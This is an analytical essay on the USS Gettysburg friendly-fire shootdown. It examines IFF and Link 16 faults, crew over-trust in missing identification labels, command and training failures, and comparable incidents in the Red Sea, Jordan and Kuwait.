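Those higher up had also not acted on the information. TWZ reports that the crew did not properly report the failures up the chain of command, while Air Force Times reports that the strike group had left a series of IFF failures essentially unaddressed. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, reports that early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that lets Gettysburg work with other units. The problems affected identification, tracking and the coordination of weapons.

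Parts of the Navy already knew that Gettysburg had trouble exchanging identities, whereas the Tornado's transponder failure in 2003 had been a complete surprise. But the officers deciding whether to fire did not take the problem into account. Vice Admiral George Wikoff accepted some of the responsibility when he signed off on the investigation. He wrote that as fleet commander he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its proficiency, and that an accurate assessment "would have inspired a questioning attitude".

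### How a missing label became evidence of a missile

Investigators concluded that "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly contributed to the error. Breaking Defense also reports a finding that people throughout the chain of command relied too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology. This is the publication's paraphrase, but it is the closest to an official finding of over-trust in this case.

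The "unknown" label was accurate, since the system had not identified the jets. The crew's mistake was to assume that the system would have recognised them if they had been friendly. On that assumption, a contact without a friend label is probably not friendly, and during a missile attack the obvious alternative is a missile.

How much a missing label reveals depends on how likely the equipment is to be working. Suppose, with invented figures, that a working IFF system labels 95 percent of friendly aircraft correctly, a faulty one labels none, and a missile never receives a friend label. If h is the probability that the system is working, a missing label is this many times as probable for a missile as for a friend:

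1 / (1 − 0.95h)

The last column of the table assumes that, based on all the other evidence, the track was equally likely to be a missile or a friend.

| Probability that the IFF is working | Strength of a missing label as evidence of a missile | Resulting probability of a missile |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 90% | 6.9 to 1 | 87% |
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| 0% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Even a 10 percent chance of a fault makes the evidence about a third as strong, so an officer who treats a small chance of a fault as zero will be much too confident in the evidence.

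Link 16 can make the false confidence worse, because a second missing identification would seem to confirm the first when both might have the same cause. Suppose an officer believes that IFF and Link 16 are both working, that each would identify 95 percent of friends, and that they miss friends independently. On those assumptions, a missile is 400 times as likely as a friend to lack both identifications. If there is a 20 percent chance of a single fault that blocks both, the ratio drops to about 5 to 1.

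The two systems on Gettysburg may have shared a fault. Months before the investigation came out, Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote about the accident in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He claimed that Mode 5 replies, PPLI messages and electronic warfare reports were all getting stuck in Aegis's command and decision software. The investigation's account of missing Mode 5 replies and a PPLI problem fits his claim, but the passages quoted in the press do not confirm that the two problems had a common cause.

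The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed was a separate mistake. An officer who is sure that no friendly aircraft are in the air can conclude without IFF that an incoming track is hostile. But each mistake made the other harder to discover. A friend label would have shown the crew that some jets were still flying, and knowing this would have given them reason to wonder why none of the jets had a label.

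Eyer also writes that, with the strike group under attack, the defending ships had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under such a rule, a missing label meets a condition for firing. He adds that Aegis automatically challenges a target before any missile launch and blocks the launch if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. If so, this last safeguard depended on the same IFF equipment that was failing. Neither claim appears in the press accounts of the official findings.

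In the standard terms, this was neither a commission error, because the display was not wrong to show "unknown", nor a typical omission error, because the crew took the absence of an expected signal as a reason to act. The crew needed to know that the absence of a friend label meant very little that night. Telling them to be more sceptical of hostile labels would not have helped, since the public accounts mention no automated hostile label.

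### The finding that the crew could have held fire

The investigators did not accept the faulty equipment as an excuse. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and judged it wrong given all the information available to him. They also wrote that people at several levels could have prevented the incident.

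Some of that information is public. At 23:25, the strike group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the colour for friends, on what the group had taken for an enemy missile. So at least one display in the group showed the right identity at about the time of the first shot. It is unclear whether anyone could have told Gettysburg's captain in time.

Eyer describes earlier chances to avoid the mistake. By his account, an operator on Gettysburg received a valid reply from the jet before the helicopter landing. The ship then reduced its radar coverage, and after the crew detected the jet again, they wrongly reported it as a "vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming anti-ship missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar signals but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking up, and the software delayed the message. Someone on the carrier also said over the air defence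 circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for others to notice.

If these details are right, there was strong evidence against firing, but it was spread among people who did not combine it. The details are unofficial, and Eyer does not name his informants. He also writes that CEC was down, but the watchstanders said that IFF was not correlating with CEC, which suggests that CEC was running at least some of the time.

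The investigators' standard also leaves room for hindsight. "Information available to the captain" could mean what he knew, what was on a screen near him, or what someone in the group could have told him if asked. The investigators wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. He may not have known which question to ask, and a missile attack leaves little time for questions. The main press accounts do not give the jets' speed and height, which would show how closely the jets resembled missiles.

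Still, the captain had reason for caution even without knowing the jets' identity. The ship's IFF had failed several times during the deployment and the data link had been unreliable for weeks, although public accounts do not show how much of this his crew had told him. He did know that commanders had given some jets a new task that night. The investigators concluded that he was in a position to understand and reduce the risks from both the equipment and the crew's lack of proficiency. This criticism is fairer than blaming him for not recognising two particular tracks in the last minute, because he could have dealt with those risks before the attack began.

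### Command, training and teamwork

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. The summary does not mention IFF or Link 16.

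Crews can partly make up for a broken IFF if they know when and where friendly aircraft will return. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes, and members of its watch team did not understand the strikes' timing or the plan for the aircraft's return. The carrier air wing's air defence briefing had not reached every unit involved, and the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it. The ship therefore had no good substitute when the electronic evidence failed.

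Gettysburg had also operated with the rest of the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships on the US East Coast had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. One strike group official told investigators that they had never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. A longer exercise might have exposed the IFF faults as well as the gaps in teamwork, because friendly jets would have appeared as unknowns when nobody was shooting.

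Investigators also thought that "physiological and psychological factors", possibly including fatigue according to Business Insider, might have impaired the watch team. The investigators criticised the admiral in charge of the strike group for not stopping the second shot. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that subordinates have some freedom to act, but that a superior must override an order that may be wrong or dangerous.

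These human failures arguably deserve more weight than the software. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem with IFF was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". More than 30 American surface warships took part in the fighting, but no other American ship is publicly known to have shot down a friendly aircraft in that campaign. If many ships had the same fault, something about Gettysburg or its situation must also have contributed to the shootdown.

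The argument has limits, because the other ships may have had milder faults or fewer friendly jets returning during an attack. Near misses may also stay secret. US Central Command's first announcement mentioned only the jet that Gettysburg destroyed, and the Navy did not officially describe the near miss until almost a year later.

Eyer was partly right when he predicted that the Navy would blame the captain and leave wider problems alone. The investigation put most of the blame on Hodges, and the public summary left out the equipment, but the full report also criticised senior officers and described the technical faults. According to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025), Hodges had finished his tour and handed over the ship in a ceremony at sea. Some news reports say that the Navy "relieved" him in January 2025, which can sound like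 a dismissal. The Navy says that it held those involved accountable but will not say how.

### Repairs and retraining

Officials said in December 2025 that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. They described the IFF problem as a software fault that the Navy and its contractors had worked aggressively to fix, but one officer said the Navy and its contractors were still "on a path" to clearing the backlog of such faults. The officials did not say how much of the money was spent on IFF or how many ships had received the new software.

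The Navy also introduced 15 training initiatives, led by its centre for surface and mine warfare, and set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage so that lessons from accidents reach future training. TWZ's account does not list the initiatives. A senior official told Breaking Defense that he could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything that could go wrong.

There appears to be no public evidence yet that shows whether these measures have worked. To test the software, the Navy could fly aircraft with known, working transponders and count how often ships running the old and new versions show them as unknown. The Pentagon's testers may provide some independent evidence when they report on the version of CEC for Aegis ships.

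Better software should make IFF faults rarer, but crews also need to notice the ones that remain. A display could show the proportion of known friendly aircraft with a current Mode 5 reply and warn the crew when that proportion falls. Trainers could test crews by switching off Mode 5 replies without warning during an exercise, then measuring how long they take to notice and whether they treat unknown tracks differently afterwards. It is unclear whether any of the 15 initiatives includes such a test.

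### The German frigate, Tower 22 and Kuwait

In February 2024, during the same Red Sea campaign, a German warship mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned. The malfunction does not explain why the crew took the drone for an enemy. They may have accepted a wrong label or drawn the wrong conclusion from a missing reply, or the Americans may not have told them the drone was there. Without an official finding on the cause, the case shows only that another crew misidentified a friendly aircraft.

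In January 2024 a drone struck Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, and killed three US soldiers. Early news reports suggested that the defenders had made the opposite mistake, taking the drone for an American one that was returning at the same time.

Ammon News' *Report reveals failures behind attack on U.S. base in Jordan*, which draws on the military's later investigation, gives a different account. Shortly after 4 a.m., troops in the operations centre received a report that a channel linked to local militias had posted about plans for a drone attack. At about 5.30 a.m., they were watching an American drone finish a surveillance flight. A minute later the screen pinged and showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the team was following the friendly drone with its camera.

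On that account, the system did not label the attacker a friend and did prompt the team, so the failure seems to have been one of attention. The early reports could still be partly right if someone noticed the unknown object and assumed it was the returning drone, but this account does not describe anyone doing so.

The US Air Force lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, reportedly to friendly fire. Investigators do not appear to have published official findings on what the people who fired saw on their displays, whether the jets' transponders were responding, or whether anyone had evidence that the jets were friendly. Until they do, the losses cannot count as evidence for or against automation bias.
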